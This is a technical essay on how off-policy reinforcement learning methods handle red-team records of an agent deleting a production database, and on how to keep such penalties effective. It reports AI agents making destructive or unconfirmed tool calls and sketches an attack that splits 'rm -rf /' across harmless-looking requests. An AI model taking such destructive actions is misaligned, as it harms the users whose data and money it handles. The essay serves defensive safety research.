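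In their case for TOPR, Le Roux and colleagues similarly argue that guaranteed stability generally requires a baseline as low as the smallest reward, which effectively removes the negative examples. This is the −1 row in the table, where deletions have no weight. A baseline between −0.5 and −1 satisfies Arnal and colleagues' condition and still penalizes deletion. But even at −0.9 the agent stops inspecting the data, because the red team's model almost never inspected it.

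Cao and colleagues say the intuition behind AsymRE is that failures from another policy are not particularly worth learning from. They also show that lowering the baseline is equivalent to assuming the most pessimistic rewards still consistent with the data. Such pessimism is useful for actions that are rare in the data, such as inspection, because their value is uncertain, but it doesn't justify ignoring deletion, which appears in half the records and always has the same reward.

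### Adaptive clipping limits

*BAPO* keeps PPO's clip but adjusts its limits at every update. In its experiments with stale data, punished tokens outnumbered rewarded ones and contributed more to the loss. According to the paper, this happened because the model wrote longer answers to hard problems, so failed answers contained more tokens, and because it failed more often early in training.

The researchers then changed each limit separately. Lowering the lower limit, which allows more penalties on unlikely tokens, reduced performance and made the model's outputs lose variety faster. Raising the upper limit, which allows more rewards for unlikely tokens, improved performance. These results are direct evidence against restoring the penalties that PPO removes, at least for stale mathematics data. They partly conflict with the early gains that Qi and colleagues saw when they removed the lower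 limit for unlikely tokens. *BAPO* also warns that such penalties can make gradients explode, but a softmax keeps the gradient on the logits bounded.

BAPO raises the clipping limits in small steps until rewarded tokens provide at least 40% of the loss. The lower limit can rise from 0.6 to 0.9 and the upper one from 1.2 to 3. On two years of AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.7% with BAPO and 64.2% with GRPO, while a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 83.5% with BAPO and 81.7% with GRPO.

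With μ(d) = 0.5, a record of d would have no gradient until the agent deleted the database in at least 30% of such situations, or 45% with the lower limit at its maximum. The records could also weaken other penalties. BAPO's formula measures each token's share by its loss, and a clipped record of d still has a loss of 0.6 to 0.9 even though its gradient is zero. Failures would therefore appear to dominate a batch with many recorded deletions, and BAPO would respond by raising its limits. Raising the lower limit removes penalties on the agent's own mistakes.

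### Learning slowly from failures in mobile apps

*Succeed or Learn Slowly* (Papoudakis, Coste and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence closest to tool-using agents. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model to operate Android phones, with a reward only for completing the task, and tested it on 80 tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark that runs real apps in an emulator.

The SoLS method applies an unclipped, importance-weighted update to actions with a positive advantage. It penalizes an action with a negative advantage only if the action's importance ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2. The researchers argue that penalizing a bad action raises the probability of other tokens throughout the vocabulary, including many that don't belong in a valid command. SoLS also stores recent steps from successful attempts in a replay buffer and mixes them into later updates.

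| Method | How it treats failures | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human demonstrations | doesn't use them | 22.1% |
| PPO, without replay | clipped penalties | 28.3% |
| A2C with replay | importance-weighted penalties, no clip | 32.1% |
| DigiRL with replay | filters them out | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o with a separate model to locate buttons | no reinforcement learning | 43.8% |
| SoLS with replay | penalties only near the current policy | 51.3% |

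The comparison with A2C is the most informative, because SoLS and A2C treat successes the same way. Limiting the penalties raised the completion rate by 19 points. SoLS also did better than DigiRL, which avoids negative updates, so penalties on examples close to the current policy may have helped. This fits DeepSeek's advice to learn from one's own mistakes.

However, the replay buffer contains only successes, so every punished action came from the agent's own recent attempts, and the experiment didn't test failures from another model. SoLS also drops penalties with ratios above 1.2, so it's unclear from the comparison whether those or the low-ratio penalties did the damage. The high-ratio penalties seem the more likely cause, because importance weighting in A2C already shrinks the low-ratio ones. Papoudakis and colleagues warn that SoLS may struggle to correct serious flaws in the initial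 policy because its negative updates are conservative.

### Would these tests detect more deletions?

These experiments all measured the share of problems or tasks completed, not how often a model takes a rare catastrophic action. That share would barely change if such an action became much more common.

The AndroidWorld results for SoLS come from three runs of 80 tasks, or 240 attempts. Suppose every attempt gave the agent one chance to delete something important, and training raised the probability of deletion from one in a million to one in a thousand. The chance of seeing even one deletion would be only 21%. The completion rate would fall by at most 0.1 points, while the reported uncertainty is ±1.2 points. A method could therefore score best on the benchmark and still make deletion a thousand times more likely.

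Losing a single negative example also does much less harm when it shows a common mathematical mistake, which the model will probably repeat soon, than when it shows a deletion that may never recur during training.

A more informative experiment would train two copies of an agent on the same recorded deletions, masking the records for only one of them. The researchers could read π(d) from both copies and test them in situations where the agent deletes the database about 1% of the time, as in the earlier example of the misleading error message. Tests of ordinary tasks, including legitimate deletions, would show how much the unmasked penalties had hurt performance.

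So far, the evidence supports masking remote failures in some kinds of ordinary stale data, but there is little evidence about masking a small set of recorded catastrophes. DeepSeek's mask uses only the advantage and the two policies' probabilities, so it treats an outdated wrong answer and a recorded deletion the same way. A developer who wants to keep the penalty on deletions has to label those records and exempt them from both the mask and PPO's clip.

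## Separate losses, anchors and mixed batches

A developer can also leave PPO or GRPO unchanged for the agent's own attempts and penalize recorded deletions through a second loss:

total loss = RL loss on the agent's own attempts + λ × average of ℓ(d) over the recorded deletions.

The second loss, ℓ, contains no importance ratio between π and μ, so PPO's clipping does not affect it. The coefficient λ sets its strength. Because the trainer averages the records separately, they do not affect the group's mean and standard deviation, and adding more of them reduces noise without strengthening the penalty. If the trainer pooled all tokens into one average, a 20-token call alongside eight responses of 1,000 tokens would make up only 0.25% of the loss. The penalty would also roughly halve whenever the responses doubled in length.

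Researchers have combined losses this way since at least 2017, when interpolated policy gradients mixed an on-policy gradient with one from a learned critic and replayed data. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO plus an ordinary language-modeling loss on pre-training text, to preserve skills that PPO alone eroded.

### One update with two losses

Suppose asking for confirmation now earns an average reward of 0.5, inspecting the data earns 0.8, making a backup earns 0 and deletion still earns −1. The agent's average reward is then 0.51. The trainer samples attempts from the current policy and computes the usual gradient, which on average pushes each action's logit by π(a) × (reward − 0.51). It then runs the current model over the recorded deletion to compute the gradient of the second loss, which requires π(d) but not μ(d). It adds the two gradients and takes one step. The table uses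 the full-strength penalty, ℓ(d) = log π(d), with λ = 0.01.

| Action | Push from the agent's own attempts | Push from the recorded deletion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| d: delete the database | −0.0000015 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Ask for confirmation | −0.007 | +0.007 | 0 |
| Inspect the data | +0.058 | +0.002 | +0.060 |
| Make a backup and stop | −0.051 | +0.001 | −0.050 |

The second loss makes the push against deletion more than 6,000 times as strong, but rewards still determine most of what happens to the safe actions. With a step size of 1, the penalty alone would reduce π(d) to one in a billion in roughly 350 to 520 updates.

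A larger λ would be faster but riskier. Above about 0.13, the penalty's side effect on asking outweighs the reward for inspecting, and the agent at first shifts towards asking even though inspecting earns more. The full-strength penalty also has no stopping point, so other second losses are worth considering.

### Unlikelihood, thresholds and safe examples

*Unlikelihood training*, introduced in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), minimizes −log(1 − π(d)), which can't fall below zero. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) describes using it to reduce repeated phrases, with equal numbers of unlikelihood and ordinary likelihood updates. The table compares the unlikelihood loss with three alternatives, before multiplying by λ.

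| Second loss | Push on d at one in a million | Push on d at 1% | Push on asking at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-strength penalty | −1 | −0.99 | +0.7 |
| Unlikelihood | −0.000001 | −0.01 | +0.0000007 |
| Threshold penalty, limit of one in a million | 0 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Imitate asking for confirmation | −0.000001 | −0.01 | +0.3 |

Unlikelihood pushes d's logit down by π(d), about as hard as on-policy training does on average when the penalty for a deletion is 1. It therefore loses the signal just as importance weighting does, although it doesn't need μ. This is less of a problem for repeated phrases, to which models often assign high probability. Setting λ to the true harm of a deletion, say 1,000,000, would give a push of 1 now, but if the probability of deletion ever rose to 1%, the push would be 10,000 and would swamp the rest of the batch.

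Applying unlikelihood to each token separately makes things worse. The gradient pushing down a token's logit equals the token's probability. In the earlier five-token call, it would be 0.7 on the name of the database tool, 0.9 on "production" and 0.000001 on "delete". Restricting the loss to "delete" protects the other tokens but leaves almost no gradient.

A threshold penalty keeps the full strength but adds a stopping point. The version in the table is a construction for illustration:

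ℓ(d) = max(0, log π(d) − log κ),

where κ is the highest probability the developer will accept. The penalty is zero below κ and has full strength above it. With κ set to one in a million, the records have no effect on the current agent, but they start to act as soon as deletion becomes more likely than that. PPO's clip, by contrast, would wait until π(d) reached 40%.

In the earlier example, rewards for similar tool calls pushed the logit of d up by 0.001 per update. With λ = 0.01, the threshold penalty would be strong enough to hold π(d) near κ. It would need to be active in only about a tenth of updates, so its side effects on the safe actions would shrink accordingly. Its main weakness is that it limits only the calls on the list.

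Imitating a safe action provides a gradient however rare deletion is, but hardly any of that gradient is specific to deletion. One step of size 1 towards asking lowers the probability of deletion by 17%, but it also lowers the probability of inspecting by 32% and of making a backup by 25%. In this simple policy, the probabilities of the other safe actions always fall faster than the probability of deletion. Using safe examples in the agent's current proportions would avoid this, but the average gradient would then be almost zero. Safe examples are therefore most useful where the agent still makes the mistake fairly often, or where what it learns carries over to other situations.

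### Tests with destructive tool calls

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, tested both safe examples and penalties on tool-using agents. They built a simulated office where an agent must get the user's confirmation before it deletes an event or sends an email. The original model, Qwen3-4B, made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 tasks. Supervised training on correct examples eliminated these calls. It also made the bad actions about 1,100 times less likely per token than under the original model, without penalizing them.

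The habit didn't carry over to new tools. In a simulated shop absent from training, the original model made 7 unconfirmed payments, cancellations or refunds in 547 tasks. After supervised training on office tasks, it made between 24 and 37, depending on the data mix. When asked to buy an item, the trained models paid without confirmation in about half or more of the tasks. This is a serious drawback of relying on safe examples, because an agent can look safe on familiar tools while becoming less safe on others.

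They then continued training for 300 steps with a loss much like the combined one above, except that supervised learning took the place of reinforcement learning. Half of the small batches contained only correct examples. The others contained pairs of a good and a bad action, and for two of the methods the loss was

−log π(good action) + 0.3 × penalty on the bad action.

The penalty was either unlikelihood or NPO. A third method used DPO on the same pairs, and a control group continued training on correct examples alone. The "harder office tasks" in the table include unfamiliar kinds of request and distracting tools.

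| Second stage | Harder office tasks completed | Shop tasks completed | Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct examples only | 81.3% | 83.7% | 24 |
| With unlikelihood | 77.8% | 62.9% | 16 |
| With NPO | 77.4% | 71.3% | 16 |
| With DPO | 78.7% | 67.1% | 5 |

Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the negative examples added nothing useful. A safety-minded developer might care about one exception, the drop from 24 to 5 destructive calls with DPO, but it came with a loss of 17 points in completed shop tasks. The smaller drop with unlikelihood probably had little to do with penalties on destructive calls. Using only pairs that penalized refusing to call a tool again resulted in 16 destructive calls, while leaving those pairs out and keeping 17 other kinds of mistake resulted in 23.

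The penalties also affected legitimate behavior. One kind of pair discouraged handling several items one at a time when a single call could handle them all. After unlikelihood training, success at adding several products to a shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%.

This is some of the most relevant evidence on mixed losses because it involves destructive tool calls. But most of the 7,580 pairs covered wasted calls and other ordinary errors, and the penalty coefficient was 30 times the one in the database example. The results are more a warning about broad sets of negative examples than a test of a few recorded catastrophes.

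Supervised safety training largely survived later reinforcement learning in *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model to operate a computer, using examples of ordinary tasks, tasks in which the agent avoids a hazard such as a phishing page and carries on, and refusals of harmful requests. They then applied GRPO to ordinary tasks only. Task success rose from 49.7% to 54.2%, while the share of attacks the agent avoided fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. This is encouraging, but the agent still failed to avoid over a third of the attacks, so we can learn little from this test about whether an action with a probability of one in a million became more likely.

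### Regression towards a target probability

Some methods give each action a target probability, which also gives a penalty a natural stopping point. OAPL, which Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, propose for stale data, minimizes

(β log(π(a) / μ(a)) − A)².

The importance ratio appears here, but it doesn't multiply the gradient as an importance weight does. It measures how far the policy has moved from μ, which acts as an anchor. The loss is zero when

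π(a) = μ(a) × exp(A/β),

so a smaller β allows larger changes. The formula comes from maximizing the reward minus β times the KL divergence from μ. OAPL estimates the advantage by subtracting β log(average of exp(r/β)) from the reward r, with the average taken over a group of responses.

This works sensibly for stale data. If an older copy of the agent produced d with probability one in a million, the target with β = 0.1 and A = −1 is about 22,000 times lower than that. The penalty weakens as π(d) approaches the target and stops when π(d) reaches it.

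With the red team's records, however, the anchor is 0.5. The target is 0.5 × exp(−10), or about 0.000023, which is 23 times the agent's current probability of deletion, so the regression trains the agent to delete the database more often. OAPL's own estimate of the advantage raises the target further, to about 0.000045.

Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, rewrite the regression in a form that makes the problem easy to see. Up to a constant factor, each record moves the parameters in the direction

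[A − β log(π(a) / μ(a))] × ∇log π(a).

The bracket acts as the record's effective advantage. For d it is −1 + 13.1β, because the logarithm of the ratio is −13.1.

| β | Target for π(d) | Effective advantage of d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | +12.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.0023% | +0.31 |
| 0.05 | about one in a billion | −0.34 |
| 0.01 | practically zero | −0.87 |

The sign changes at a β of about 0.076. On stale data, any β gives a penalty at first, so a developer who tuned β on that data could easily choose a value that rewards deletion in the red team's records.

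Ritter and colleagues had no such records. They trained on responses from a copy of the model that was up to 400 updates old, and they emptied the data buffer whenever they refreshed the copy. OAPL beat GRPO with importance sampling on mathematics competitions. On programming problems, it matched an existing model, DeepCoder, with about a third as many generated responses. Training without importance weights can therefore tolerate very stale data, but a permanent store of foreign records would break OAPL's rule that all data come from the current anchor.

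### Lambert-tempered targets

Sakhi and colleagues also found that the policy OAPL settles on usually differs from the intended target, because the probabilities of all responses have to add up to 1. For samples from an older copy of the model, the ratio ρ between the final policy and that copy satisfies

log ρ + τρ = A/β,

where τ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up. If τ is zero, the result is the intended target. If τ is positive, responses with high advantages gain less probability than intended, which makes training more cautious. If τ is negative, they gain more, and training becomes unstable. The solution uses a function called Lambert W, so the paper describes the resulting policies as Lambert-tempered.

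OAPL's estimate of the advantage gives a slightly negative τ when groups are finite. The paper instead uses the reward minus the group mean plus β, which guarantees τ is at least 1. In tests on mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model, this version stayed stable with β from 0.1 down to 0.001 and with data up to 256 updates old. OAPL collapsed when β was small.

Tempering barely affects d, because d's target ratio is so small that τρ is negligible. The target is still μ(d) × exp(A/β). The new advantage makes the trap worse. The red team's average reward is −0.5, so with β = 0.1 a deletion has an advantage of −0.4 and a target probability of about 0.9%. The direction becomes correct only when β is below about 0.035. The new version was stable at such values, so it could in principle handle these records, but in both the analysis and the tests, μ is an older copy of the model.

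### Using the agent itself as the anchor

As with TOPR, a simpler solution is to take the records from the red team but the anchor from a frozen copy of the agent. The analysis by Cao and colleagues supports this separation. Besides the product of importance ratios, they identify a second way to leave the best policy unchanged. It combines a penalty for moving away from a reference model with a suitable baseline. The advantage of a record is then

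r − β log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) − the group average of the same quantity.

If the reference model π_ref is the agent before training, the logarithm starts at zero. Half of the red team's records are deletions, so a deletion starts with an advantage of −0.5 and a safe action with +0.5. With β = 0.1, training settles when π(d) has fallen by a factor of about 22,000, to roughly one in 22 billion.

Every record's advantage is zero at the final policy, so it no longer matters that the red team almost never inspected the data. If the safe actions all have a reward of 0, as in the original example, their probabilities return to 70%, 20% and 10%. Full-strength updates on the same records would have left the agent always asking for confirmation.

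The guarantee requires the records to cover everything that the policies under consideration might do, and its error bound grows with the square root of 1 plus a measure of the mismatch between those policies and μ. For a policy that always inspects the data, that measure is 999, because the red team's model inspects only once in a thousand decisions. Recovering the 20% for inspection could therefore be slow. The proof also requires that each action always leads to the same next situation, which holds when a model writes text by itself but not when a tool returns unpredictable errors. The result is theoretical and has yet to be tested on recorded catastrophes.

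A*-PO, an earlier method that inspired OAPL, also uses a fixed reference policy as its anchor. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) describes its two stages. The trainer first samples from the reference policy to estimate the best achievable value for each prompt, then trains the current policy on its own responses. A*-PO therefore avoids the trap but never trains on d.

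The anchor has to stay frozen here too. *KARL* (2026), which applies OAPL to agents that search for information, replaces the reference with the latest policy after each iteration. If a developer did the same while keeping records of d, each iteration would lower the target by another factor of 22,000.

A badly chosen anchor can also reduce a penalty to almost nothing. In a failed first round of experiments, Kovalenko and Redchych used the original model as NPO's reference, although supervised training had already made the bad actions about 1,100 times less likely per token. With that reference, a correctly scaled NPO penalty on a 20-token call would start with a weight of about 0.0000017, close to the importance ratio of d.

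### Letting the agent continue a recorded episode

A recording can be useful even if the trainer never penalizes the recorded deletion. The trainer can restore the situation just before the deletion, give the agent the recorded history and let it choose what to do next. The continuation comes from π, so its ratios start at 1 and ordinary PPO or GRPO works. The loss covers only the continuation.

This helps if the recorded history leads to a situation where the agent makes mistakes often enough to sample. Suppose that in the history, another model opened a file of credentials and then saw the misleading error message. If the agent continues from there and deletes the database 1% of the time, a group of eight continuations has a 7.7% chance of containing at least one deletion. About 450 groups, or 3,600 continuations, would provide 35 groups with a deletion, compared with the 35 million attempts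 in the earlier estimate. If the agent still deletes the database only once in a million continuations, the recorded history doesn't help.

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) paired recorded histories with safe responses. In the attacks, a user spreads a harmful task over several harmless-looking requests. For example, the user asks for a function that returns "rm -rf", then one that returns "/", and finally tells the agent to run the two together. The researchers recorded the history up to the last request and discarded cases where the harm had already happened. They got the safe response by showing the same model the whole task at once, which made its purpose obvious, and audited the result. They then trained an added encoder to produce the safe response from the original history, without changing the model itself.

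The attacks then succeeded less than 8% of the time, compared with roughly 20% to 34% under the strongest competing defense. The rate stayed below 7% for eight groups of tools absent from training. Transfer was much better than in the simulated shop, perhaps because the encoder summarizes the risk in the whole history without relying on particular tool formats. However, the method used no reinforcement learning, and the failures were common ones.

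### Mixing successes and failures

*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is one of the clearest tests of reinforcement learning that keeps negative examples at full strength. For each task, the agent makes four of its eight attempts from scratch. It then reviews each of these, identifies the turn where it went wrong and tries again from that turn with written advice. The trainer removes the advice from the training data, so the retries become slightly off-policy examples.

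R3L leaves the shared history out of the loss, as in the recorded episodes above. It uses no importance ratio, clipping or penalty for drifting from a reference model. Failures keep their normal advantages. The best attempts in a group get an advantage of 3, and other above-average attempts have their advantages tripled. A separate supervised loss trains the agent to review its attempts and correct them.

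This guarantees that rewards outweigh penalties when each attempt either succeeds or fails. With one success in eight attempts, the success has an advantage of 3 and the seven failures total about −2.6. With seven successes, the successes total 21 and the one failure has an advantage of −2.6. According to the earlier analysis of full-strength updates, this balance is safer.

The table shows the average reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on household tasks in ALFWorld and on a simulated shopping site, WebShop.

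| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.720 | 0.614 |
| R3L without larger advantages for successes | 0.881 | 0.646 |
| R3L without retries | 0.894 | 0.628 |
| R3L | 0.928 | 0.663 |

Giving successes more weight clearly helped, but R3L beat GRPO even without it. The gap was much smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model, which on ALFWorld scored 0.948 against 0.933. GRPO's results on ALFWorld seem to vary, since its reward leveled off at about 0.4 in the run the paper uses to illustrate instability.

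R3L shows that training on failures can remain stable without importance ratios or clipping. But Shi and colleagues collected new attempts after every update, and all the failures came from the agent itself, so the result may not hold for a fixed set of attempts from other sources.

### What to log during training

Training programs usually report the clip fraction, the share of tokens whose gradient PPO removes, as a single number. In the unstable GRPO run that Shi and colleagues describe, it rose to 30%, but we can't tell from that figure whether the clip was removing rewards or penalties. A developer who uses recorded deletions should split the clip fraction by the sign of the advantage and by the source of the data. Even then, counting tokens can be misleading. In the five-token call, PPO clips only "delete", which is 20% of the tokens but about 70% of the total push against the call.

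It also helps to log the size of each loss's gradient before the trainer adds the gradients together. In the update at the start of this section, the gradient from the agent's own attempts has a length of about 0.078 and the gradient from the recorded deletion has a length of about 0.012, so the records contribute 14% of the combined length. With λ = 1 they would contribute 94%. This share can grow even if λ stays fixed, because the reward gradient shrinks as the agent masters its tasks, while the gradient of a full-strength penalty doesn't.

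The loss on the records is a poor measure of success. In Kovalenko and Redchych's failed first round, the negative loss went to zero as intended. But the penalty had also covered the tokens that close a tool call, and models trained with NPO and DPO left between 29% and 68% of their calls unclosed. The researchers saw the problem only when they let the models attempt new tasks.

A developer should therefore also track the log-probabilities of dangerous calls that are absent from training, such as dropping the tables in a migration script, and of legitimate calls, such as deleting a temporary table. If only the recorded call becomes less likely, the agent has learned to avoid just that command. If the legitimate calls become less likely too, the penalty is too broad.
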